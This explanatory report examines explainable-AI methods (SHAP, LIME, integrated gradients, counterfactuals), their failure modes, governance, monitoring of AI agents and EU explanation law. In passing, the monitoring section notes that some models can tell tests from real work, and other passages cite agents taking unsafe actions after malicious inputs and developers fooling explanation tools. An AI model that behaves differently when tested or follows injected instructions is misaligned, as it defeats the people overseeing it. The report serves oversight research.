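# Explainable AI, ethical governance and continuous monitoring as conditions for deploying human-level AI

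## What the three frameworks are and what human-level AI asks of them

Organisations use explainable artificial intelligence (AI), ethical governance and continuous monitoring to decide whether an AI system is fit to deploy and whether to keep it in use. Explainable AI is a set of methods for finding out why a system produced a given output. Ethical governance consists of the principles, rules and offices that determine who may decide on a system's use and who is accountable for the results. Continuous monitoring means measuring a system in use to check whether it still behaves as it did when it was approved.

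All three frameworks were developed for systems that did one job, such as scoring loan applications. Human-level AI, meaning AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual tasks, would do many jobs, often with nobody watching each step.

### Where the frameworks came from

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, did much to popularise the phrase "explainable AI" with a programme of that name that ran from 2017 to 2021. Machine-learning systems were becoming more accurate but harder to understand, and an analyst who cannot tell why a system flagged an image has little basis for trusting or overruling it. DARPA paid research teams to build systems that produced explanations and to test whether those explanations helped users.

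Ethical governance developed more through diplomacy. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a set of AI principles, and in November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Neither text is legally binding, but both call for transparency and for people to remain accountable. Governance therefore relied on explanation from the start, because officials cannot answer for a decision that nobody can explain.

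Monitoring came from banking and software. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another regulator, issued guidance on "model risk", the danger of losing money through a wrong or misused model. They told banks to have people independent of a model's developers validate it, to keep checking it in use, and to compare its forecasts with actual outcomes. Software engineers were developing similar habits. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe how DevOps, a style of software operations with automated checks throughout, had taken hold by 2008 and was later adapted to machine learning as MLOps. They add that these tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI requires.

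### Neural networks, language models and agents

A neural network is a very large arithmetic function built from simple units in layers. In the basic design, a unit takes the numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed curve f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result a is the unit's activation. The weights normally stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change. During training, a computer compares the network's output with the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. No engineer chooses the individual weights. Anyone with access to the network can therefore read every number in a calculation and still not know why it produced that result. Explainable AI exists to address this problem.

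A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next fragment of a text from the text so far. It assigns a probability to each possible fragment, a program picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. The choice usually involves chance, so the same request can produce different answers. Many current models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. People can read this text, but it does not necessarily show what produced the answer, and developers may not always be able to rely on it to understand the model.

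An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "scaffold" to mean the software around the model that makes this possible. In outline, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it in a browser or on a computer and adds the result to the model's text, and the model writes its next command. The institute found that the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025, and systems have advanced considerably since then.

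### Two definitions of human-level AI

Researchers more often speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that stayed vague for decades. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", grades a system by comparing it with people who already have the skill in question. For example, it would compare a system's English prose only with that of literate, fluent adults. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. To count as Competent AGI, a system must reach the 50th percentile on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The paper rates autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls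 to an agent that works alone.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measure AI against a well-educated adult, using categories from the psychology of human intelligence testing. They score ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, weight each at 10%, and add up the results. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% but lacked this memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability.

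A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. A well-educated adult cannot usually read a chest X-ray, so a system could score 100% on the second definition and still read X-rays far worse than a radiologist. A system might also match the median accountant and the median programmer by holding a client's entire file in its working memory, yet fail the memory tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, who call this workaround a "capability contortion". The definitions also differ on agency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that the intelligence-test approach omits autonomous agency and does not settle whether performance on request is enough.

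For deployment, the Morris definition is the more useful of the two. Employers compare an AI system with the people who would otherwise do the work, and as Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?*, they do not hire those people at random. The definition also separates capability from autonomy, which allows for giving a very capable system little freedom, an important option in governance. Its treatment of breadth is a weakness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who propose five degrees of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), object that Morris and colleagues allow only "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, also records this criticism. An agent that handles all of a company's office work but no science fits neither category well.

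Google DeepMind has since proposed a different standard. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Morris, propose testing AI on ten mental faculties and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. These adults are easier to recruit than skilled practitioners of every trade, but they also set a lower standard.

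By December 2026 the best systems are close to the Competent threshold. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) sets a similar standard for intellectual work on a computer only, and judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it. Mollick adds that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

In evaluations by the non-profit METR, AI models improved more on tasks with checkable results than on tasks that need judgment. METR (2026) examined another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release and found that it was substantially better at tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR's broader update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that these capabilities were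 also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Results are similar for ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Earlier, in October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average of 65% on such tasks for the leading models at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Benchmarks make models look more capable because, as Hong and colleagues explain, benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, often calibrate them against earlier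 models rather than people, and cannot stop developers from training for the test. Morris and colleagues decline to specify the share of tasks that a Competent AGI must pass, but they expect it to be very high. By that standard, the failures of judgment probably keep today's systems just short of Competent AGI.

### How the frameworks depend on one another

Suppose a lender wants to replace its credit-scoring model, and an explanation method shows that the new one relies heavily on the applicant's postcode. That finding can affect the decision only if a rule limits the use of postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity, and someone has the authority to send the model back. A committee with that authority also needs evidence, because without it the committee can approve the model only on trust.

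The committee might approve a corrected version of the model using evidence of how it treated last year's applicants. If interest rates then rise and different people start to apply, more of them may default than the model forecast. Monitoring would detect this, and would also show that the validation results in the committee's file, and perhaps the explanation, describe conditions that no longer hold. The lender would then also need a rule for how large a gap between forecast and actual defaults will suspend the model.

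Many organisations lack that last piece. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, distinguishes monitoring, which reports on a system's behaviour, from assurance, which determines whether the system may keep running, and argues that governance too often consists only of dashboards and periodic reviews. Alsayed works for a consultancy that sells AI assurance and so has an interest in this diagnosis, but the distinction is sound regardless, because an alarm only records a problem if nobody is obliged to act on it.

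Rao and colleagues point out that developers mostly gather pre-release evidence in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that some models can tell a test from ordinary work. They sort monitoring into six kinds, covering a system's functioning, infrastructure, human users, security, compliance with rules and large-scale effects. Monitoring overlaps with explainability and governance, since monitoring human factors includes checking whether users find the system transparent, and monitoring compliance requires that somebody has already set the rules.

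The evidence used to approve an agent can become outdated even if nothing outside the system changes, because an operator who gives the agent a new tool is running a system that nobody has approved. Burnell and colleagues argue that evaluators should test the whole system, including its instructions and tools, because testing the model alone reveals little about how the product will perform. The AI Security Institute's results support this argument. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a software benchmark by almost 40% over the best models with minimal scaffolding.

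### From a credit-scoring model to a general agent

The frameworks suit a credit-scoring model well, even though the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, classes credit scoring as high-risk. The model takes a fixed list of facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and missed payments, and estimates the chance of default. Validators can check the inputs, test the model on past applicants, and approve it for one purpose. A general agent has no fixed list of inputs or single purpose. Morris and colleagues concede that nobody can list all the tasks a sufficiently general system could do, and they conclude that any benchmark for one must keep growing. Validators can therefore test only a sample of tasks, and to approve the agent they have to guess that the rest are similar.

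The lender also eventually learns whether it was right, because the borrower either repays or does not. This feedback is slow, and it is missing for everyone the lender turned away, but it does not depend on anyone's opinion. Some of an agent's work can be checked in a similar way, as when a program passes or fails its tests. But people may never agree on whether a research plan or a piece of strategic advice was good. Developers have made the fastest gains on tasks where a computer can check the answer, through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success. Monitoring dashboards built on such tasks will therefore tend to overstate how capable the system is overall.

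A credit score has no effect until a person or a fixed rule acts on it, and the damage from a bad score seldom exceeds the loan or the applicant's lost chance of credit. Agents can act directly; OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, a model it has since superseded, can fill out online forms, update customer records, and install and test software. Each of these actions changes something before anyone has read an explanation of it. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how much risk it takes, and leave its tendencies largely outside their framework. That omission would hardly matter for a scoring model, but the tendencies of an agent with access to customer records are much of what an approver needs to know. The approver still has one control that doesn't depend on capability, because the operator can keep a capable agent at a low level of autonomy.

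Human review is the usual safeguard, but human-level AI is by definition at least as good at the work as many of the people who would review it. By the percentiles of Morris and colleagues, a Competent system will do a task at least as well as a randomly chosen skilled reviewer in the field roughly half the time, an Expert system 90% of the time, and an Exceptional one 99%. By contrast, a loan officer who reviews a credit score knows things about the applicant that the model never received. These odds somewhat overstate the difficulty of review, because checking work is often easier than producing it. METR's staff easily recognised that the models' evaluations were useless. But they were experts judging work in their own specialty, at which the models were still weak, and neither condition will always hold.

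The number of decisions also makes oversight harder. A large lender may score thousands of applicants a day, but the decisions are all of the same kind, so a random sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points. A firm with 500 AI agents, each taking 100 actions an hour, would have 50,000 actions to review every hour. At 30 seconds per action, that would take more than 400 reviewers. Sampling helps less here than it does for the lender, because the actions differ from one another and a single one, such as deleting a database, can matter more than all the rest. If one action in 100,000 is that bad, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. The firm would have to leave most of the reviewing to software, quite possibly another AI model, and someone would have to explain, answer for and monitor that software too.

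## Explaining a decision by its inputs

A lender that rejects a loan application may have to tell the applicant which facts counted against them. The usual technique for identifying these facts is feature attribution, which divides the credit for one output among the parts of the input, called features, such as the income and debts on a loan application, the pixels of an image or the words of a text. An attribution describes how the output depends on the inputs, but not the calculation that produces it.

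### Shapley values and SHAP

Dividing the credit is hard because features interact. Suppose a model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. Given neither income nor debt, it returns the average for all applicants, 0.50. It returns 0.70 given income alone, 0.40 given debt alone, and 0.45 given both. Income therefore adds 0.20 if it comes first but only 0.05 after debt, and neither figure is obviously better.

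In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the same problem for players who share the winnings of a joint game, by averaging each player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. For a feature i, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here F is the full set of features, v(S) is the score from the features in S alone, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Two features have two orderings, so each ordering counts for half:

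income: ½ (0.70 − 0.50) + ½ (0.45 − 0.40) = +0.125

debt: ½ (0.40 − 0.50) + ½ (0.45 − 0.70) = −0.175

The two values sum to −0.05, the gap between this applicant's score of 0.45 and the average of 0.50. If the separate effects of income and debt simply added up, the score would be 0.60. The combination lowers the score by 0.15, perhaps because high earners with large debts often defaulted in the past. The Shapley formula assigns half of that reduction to each feature, so readers can't work out the effect of the combination from the two values alone.

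Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned the idea into a practical tool called SHAP. They had to deal with two obstacles. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S. The number of sets also doubles with every feature, and an application with 20 features has more than a million. Their general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, works as follows:

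1. It picks a sample of feature sets.
2. For each set, it keeps the applicant's own values for those features, fills in the others from a background sample of applicants, and runs the model.
3. It fits a linear formula to the resulting scores, with one coefficient per feature. Very small and nearly complete sets get the most weight, since they isolate single features best.
4. It reports the coefficients, which approximate the Shapley values.

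Filling in the gaps this way assumes that features are independent, which they seldom are. The program may pair a very large mortgage with an income too low for any bank to have approved it. The explanation then depends partly on how the model treats applicants who could not exist.

Much of SHAP's reputation rests on a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that assign each feature a credit and add the credits together, and they require three properties. The credits must sum to the actual score, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. Only Shapley values satisfy all three. The theorem determines how to divide the credit fairly, but it does not establish what anyone can infer from a feature's credit.

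### LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximates the model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near the case in question. To explain how a classifier labelled a document, LIME deletes words at random to make thousands of variants and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear formula limited to a few words, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original. LIME chooses this formula, g, to keep Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² small, where f is the classifier, z is a variant and π(z) is its closeness to the original.

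Ribeiro and colleagues' best-known example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The high accuracy had hidden this fault, which was easy to see in the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two limits of LIME. A list of image patches cannot explain why a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", and a linear formula will not fit a model that is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained.

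LIME and SHAP can disagree even when both are applied correctly. Suppose LIME used the same four scores from the loan example and halved a variant's weight for each missing feature. The best linear fit would then credit income with +0.10 and debt with −0.20, while SHAP gives +0.125 and −0.175. The fitted formula would give the applicant a score of about 0.467 instead of the actual 0.45, because LIME does not require the formula to match the actual score exactly.

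Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks, and it needs access to the network's gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly, and alone it can mislead. If an output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at x = 2 is zero, even though x caused the entire rise. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore start from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, move in a straight line to the actual input x, and add up the gradients on the way:

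IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations, and the credits sum to F(x) − F(x′). These credits can differ sharply from Shapley values. One example from Sundararajan and colleagues uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, as a lender does if it lends up to the lower of an income limit and a collateral limit. With limits of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the lower limit, while the Shapley method gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the methods "somewhat subjective". They justified the straight-line path partly with uniqueness claims, to which other researchers later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives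 new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "With £3,000 less debt, you would have got the loan", rather than dividing credit among the inputs. A program finds it by searching for the input x′ closest to the original input x whose score passes the lender's cut-off. The applicant gets something to act on but learns little about the model. Pathak (2026) notes in *TRACE*, citing Wachter and colleagues, that counterfactuals are designed not to reveal the model's logic, which makes them less useful to an auditor.

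Somebody also has to define "closest" by setting how many pounds of debt count as much as a year in the same job, and by excluding changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger. The advice can also become outdated. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that methods of this kind assume a fixed model. If the lender retrains its model while the applicant is paying off the £3,000, the new model may still reject the application.

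### Testing explanations on broken networks

An explanation of a model ought to change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on saliency maps, which show attributions for an image by highlighting the important pixels. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing the networks had learned was left. Maps from plain gradients changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, did not. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, although the signs of the attributions were no longer related to the original ones.

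In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the wrong answers and did no better than chance on new images, yet several explanation methods still produced maps that traced the shape of a handwritten digit. The researchers warned that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation. An edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a trained model, produced strikingly similar pictures.

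Later work qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) found that methods that remove features, such as SHAP, reliably pass the test with random weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey, treats both 2018 tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for the task at hand.

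### When explanations disagree

Analysts tend to run several methods and hope the results agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often run into contradictions. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, with a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

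Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets. One came from COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, and had only seven features. Even so, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 features, and stronger still on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words. However, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on images divided into patches. The team also showed practitioners conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

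Some of this disagreement is predictable. *GRANITE* (2026) traces it to how a method divides interaction effects among features and how it treats correlated features. The paper proposes splitting the data into regions where these effects are small and explaining each region separately. In the loan example, separate explanations for applicants with high and low debts would have exposed the hidden 0.15. *XALIGN* (2026), a tool that displays several explanations side by side, treats agreement across methods as the most informative sign. LIME and two versions of SHAP sometimes differed on whether a feature raised or lowered the score in its case studies, which include German credit data.

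A single method can also give unstable explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of rounding a continuous feature, age, into bands without changing the classifier. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the set-up, the SHAP attributions changed substantially while the prediction stayed the same. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when the researchers reran it. An applicant aged 39 years and 11 months could therefore be given a different reason for a refusal depending on whether the lender records exact age or an age band.

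*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that better software cannot remove all of this instability. If a loan application lists both gross salary and take-home pay, one training run may produce a model that relies on salary, and another an equally accurate model that relies on take-home pay. A faithful ranking has to put salary first for one model and take-home pay first for the other. No method can do this and also keep the order the same across models, unless it sometimes declines to rank the pair. A lender would do better to report such features as a group than to name one as the main reason.

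### What an attribution cannot tell an applicant

Applicants often want to know what to change, and many people mistakenly read attributions as the answer. An attribution of +0.125 for income compares the applicant with a background of other applicants. It doesn't show whether the same applicant would score better with a slightly higher income. Suppose a model's score rises with years at the same address up to ten years and then slowly falls. Someone with 12 years would get a positive attribution for this input because they score better than the typical applicant, who has two, but another year would lower their score.

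Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is a general problem. Their theorem covers every method whose credits sum to the difference from the baseline and which, for a model that just adds up separate effects, judges each feature by its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. Suppose that someone uses the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls with income near this applicant. For a reasonably flexible class of models, in the worst case,

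specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where the two terms are the chances of being right when the score rises and when it falls. A coin toss achieves the same. The proof fixes whatever behaviour one likes close to the applicant, and then adjusts the model far away, among the background cases, until income gets any credit one likes. The same +0.125 is therefore compatible with a score that rises and with one that falls.

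A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical ones. For a very simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and compared the attributions with how a small change to one feature affected each network's output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, because they use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained. No method did much better than guessing on the image datasets.

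These results rule out the common practice of turning a list of SHAP values into advice. SHAP can still be correct as a division of credit, and for a purely linear model all the methods recover the model's behaviour exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature, running the model again and looking at the result. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would test whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%, catching over 90% of real effects with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change faster than a known rate. For a credit model that takes a millisecond per run, this would take 20 seconds.

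Attributions are even weaker evidence when a developer has something to hide. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed on three datasets that a developer can build a classifier that decides by race or gender but whose explanations from both methods look innocuous. A regulator who suspects discrimination should compare the decisions themselves across groups.

### Models simple enough to read

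In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took the more radical position that lenders, courts and hospitals should use models that people can read in full, such as a points table or a short list of rules. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a complex model in every case could replace the model. An explanation that matches it in 90% of cases is wrong for one person in ten, and the people affected cannot tell whether theirs is wrong.

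Rudin regards the usual objection to simple models, that they are less accurate, as largely a myth for data in tables with meaningful columns. For many such datasets, many different models are about equally accurate, and some of them are likely to be simple. In Rudin's example, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score built on a long questionnaire.

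Those who build explanation tools accept part of this. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", but add that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Krishna and colleagues make the same point about deep neural networks. Neither claim directly contradicts Rudin, because the clearest gains from complexity are in images, speech and text. Ribeiro and colleagues argue separately that a model with a simple form can still be unreadable. If hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a linear model, no user can follow it, even when every weight is displayed.

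Correlated features also limit what a readable model can show. A points table may give 20 points for salary and none for take-home pay, while an equally accurate table does the reverse. The table shows the lender's exact rule, but not which of the two matters to repayment. A rejected applicant mostly needs to know the rule, so this is a problem for researchers more than for lenders.

Rudin's argument is the stronger one for credit scoring. A lender can test on its own past loans how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model, and if the loss is small or zero, it has no good reason to rely on SHAP. The same is true of bail decisions and many medical risk scores. A readable model is not an option for a system that reads contracts or writes software, because no short table of rules can do that work. A lender could still combine the two by having an AI agent collect the documents and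 a points table make the decision. The table would then show exactly how the figures the agent entered led to the decision, but not how the agent arrived at those figures.

### From one decision to a long task

An agent's input is everything it has read and written so far, which after several hours may be hundreds of thousands of words. A program can still calculate how much each of those words contributed to the next word the agent writes, but the result explains very little. Each word written has its own attribution, so a day's work would produce many thousands of them. Deleting a single input word to test its effect seldom changes the output, because long records often repeat the same information. Attribution also tends to favor the most recent text. If an agent writes "now delete the old database" in its notes and then deletes the database, the attribution will highlight the note but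 won't explain why the agent wrote it, which is what the operator wants to know.

According to Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, attribution methods for language models fall into three families, which largely adapt the older ideas to text. Some remove passages and measure how the answer changes, in some cases fitting a simple formula to many random removals, much as LIME does. Others use gradients or other internal signals, and others approximate Shapley values. Qian and colleagues apply attribution to an agent's whole history, in units of steps, such as a user's message, a retrieved memory or the result from a tool. They replay the history to the model one step at a time, and after each step record the probability p of the action that the agent eventually took. The credit for step i is

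gᵢ = log p(action | steps 1 to i) − log p(action | steps 1 to i − 1)

Within the steps that matter most, each sentence is scored by how much the probability of the action falls when the sentence is removed, and by how well the sentence supports the action on its own.

In one test case, an agent instructed to favour extreme frugality recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. No error had occurred, so a search for failures would have found nothing. Across the test cases, 94% of the time the sentence ranked highest by the method was one that all five human annotators had marked as a cause. But the test covered only eight histories, all from one model, Llama-3.1-70B, which is well behind current systems.

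*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 1,351 agent histories. A language model labelled the main cause of one action in each history, and people reviewed the labels. The paper compares the replay method with a simpler one that removes each step in turn and measures how much less likely the action becomes. The table shows the share of cases in which each method ranked the main cause first.

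| What the agent did | Replaying steps in order | Removing one step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the user's task | 62% | 37% |
| Took an unsafe action | 34% | 54% |
| Refused an unsafe request | 15% | 70% |
| All cases | 37% | 54% |

Neither method is reliable, and the better choice depends on the kind of behaviour. The distance between cause and action matters even more. Removing steps identified the cause of an unsafe action in 85% of cases when the action came directly after it, but in only 37% when other steps lay in between. For ordinary actions with a more distant cause, the figure was 12%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the steps in between, which offer plausible rival causes. The method itself probably makes the problem worse, because it deletes one step and leaves the later ones unchanged. If a malicious email led the agent to write a plan, and the plan led to a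 payment, removing the email leaves the plan in place, so the payment still looks likely.

These histories were also short, averaging between 7 and 22 steps depending on the source and the kind of action. The longest had 97 steps, whereas an agent that works for a day may take thousands. Chen and colleagues assume a single main cause for each action, which becomes less realistic as tasks get longer. Both methods also need the probability that the model assigned to its action, which the developer can access but a company that rents the model may not be able to.

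An investigator can get a firmer answer by altering the suspect step and rerunning the agent from that point several times, since its choices involve chance. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same kind of direct testing for simpler models, but it takes far more computing time with an agent. Twenty reruns of a six-hour task take 120 hours of agent time, and they must run in a copy of the agent's working environment so that it does not make the payment again. The investigator also has to know which step to alter, and for now attribution scores may be most useful on long tasks for narrowing down the candidate steps.

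## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Even an accurate explanation is useless to someone who cannot act on it, and different readers need to do different things. A rejected loan applicant wants to contest the decision. A loan officer, like any operator of an AI system, has to decide quickly whether to accept its output. An investigator later wants to find the cause. If all three received the same list of SHAP values, the applicant might notice a missed payment that belongs to somebody else, but the officer would learn little about whether the score is right, and the investigator still wouldn't know why the model came to weigh the facts as it does.

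Investigators often ask about single cases, which performance statistics cannot explain. Pathak describes a fraud-detection model that processed 50,000 transactions a day with 98.46% accuracy. Auditors asked why it had denied one particular transaction. The company had both SHAP and LIME, but its team could not give an explanation that met the required standard. By Pathak's measure, which is based partly on how well SHAP and LIME agree, the team could not adequately explain 23% of all the model's decisions, or 62% of those in the riskiest category. Pathak devised both the measure and its threshold, so these figures mean little outside the company, but they suggest that explanations can be weakest for the decisions auditors care about most.

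### What EU law grants the person affected

People can hardly tell whether a system treated them unfairly if they don't know why it rejected them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives this as one reason for regulating AI in hiring and public benefits. The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to ask whether an organisation makes automated decisions about them, and to demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences (Article 15(1)(h)). Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an account of the individual decision.

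The EU's Court of Justice settled much of that dispute in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's.

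The Court suggested something close to a counterfactual explanation. SHAP values could not take its place, because they do not show what would change a score. The word "actually" also matters, since a language model can write a plausible reason for a refusal that has nothing to do with how the lender decided.

The GDPR right is clearest when a machine decides alone. A lender might try to avoid it by having an employee sign each refusal. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act covers more of the cases in which a person makes the decision using a system's output. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk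 system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is doubtful that anyone can use it yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems in the listed areas as high-risk. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same date for the requirements on these systems. A lender could therefore argue that its system is not yet legally high-risk. An applicant could reply that lawmakers did not postpone Article 86 itself. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a consolidated version of the Act's timetable, does not list it among the delayed provisions.

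Even after 2027, the amended Act will apply to high-risk systems already in service by then only if their designs later change significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, a private bank could keep its 2026 credit model and never owe an explanation under Article 86. It could still owe one under the GDPR, which for now is the safer basis for a complaint. An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the GDPR right.

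BEUC, Europe's umbrella group for consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That is a sensible test, but most experiments instead measure whether explanations help operators make better decisions.

### Whether operators decide better with explanations

In theory, an operator who sees the AI's reasons can spot bad ones and overrule it. In early experiments, people who received explained advice did better than people working alone. However, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in the studies it reviewed, the AI would have done better still without the people. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87%. Explanations could have raised accuracy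 in such studies simply by making people follow the AI more often, without helping them spot its mistakes.

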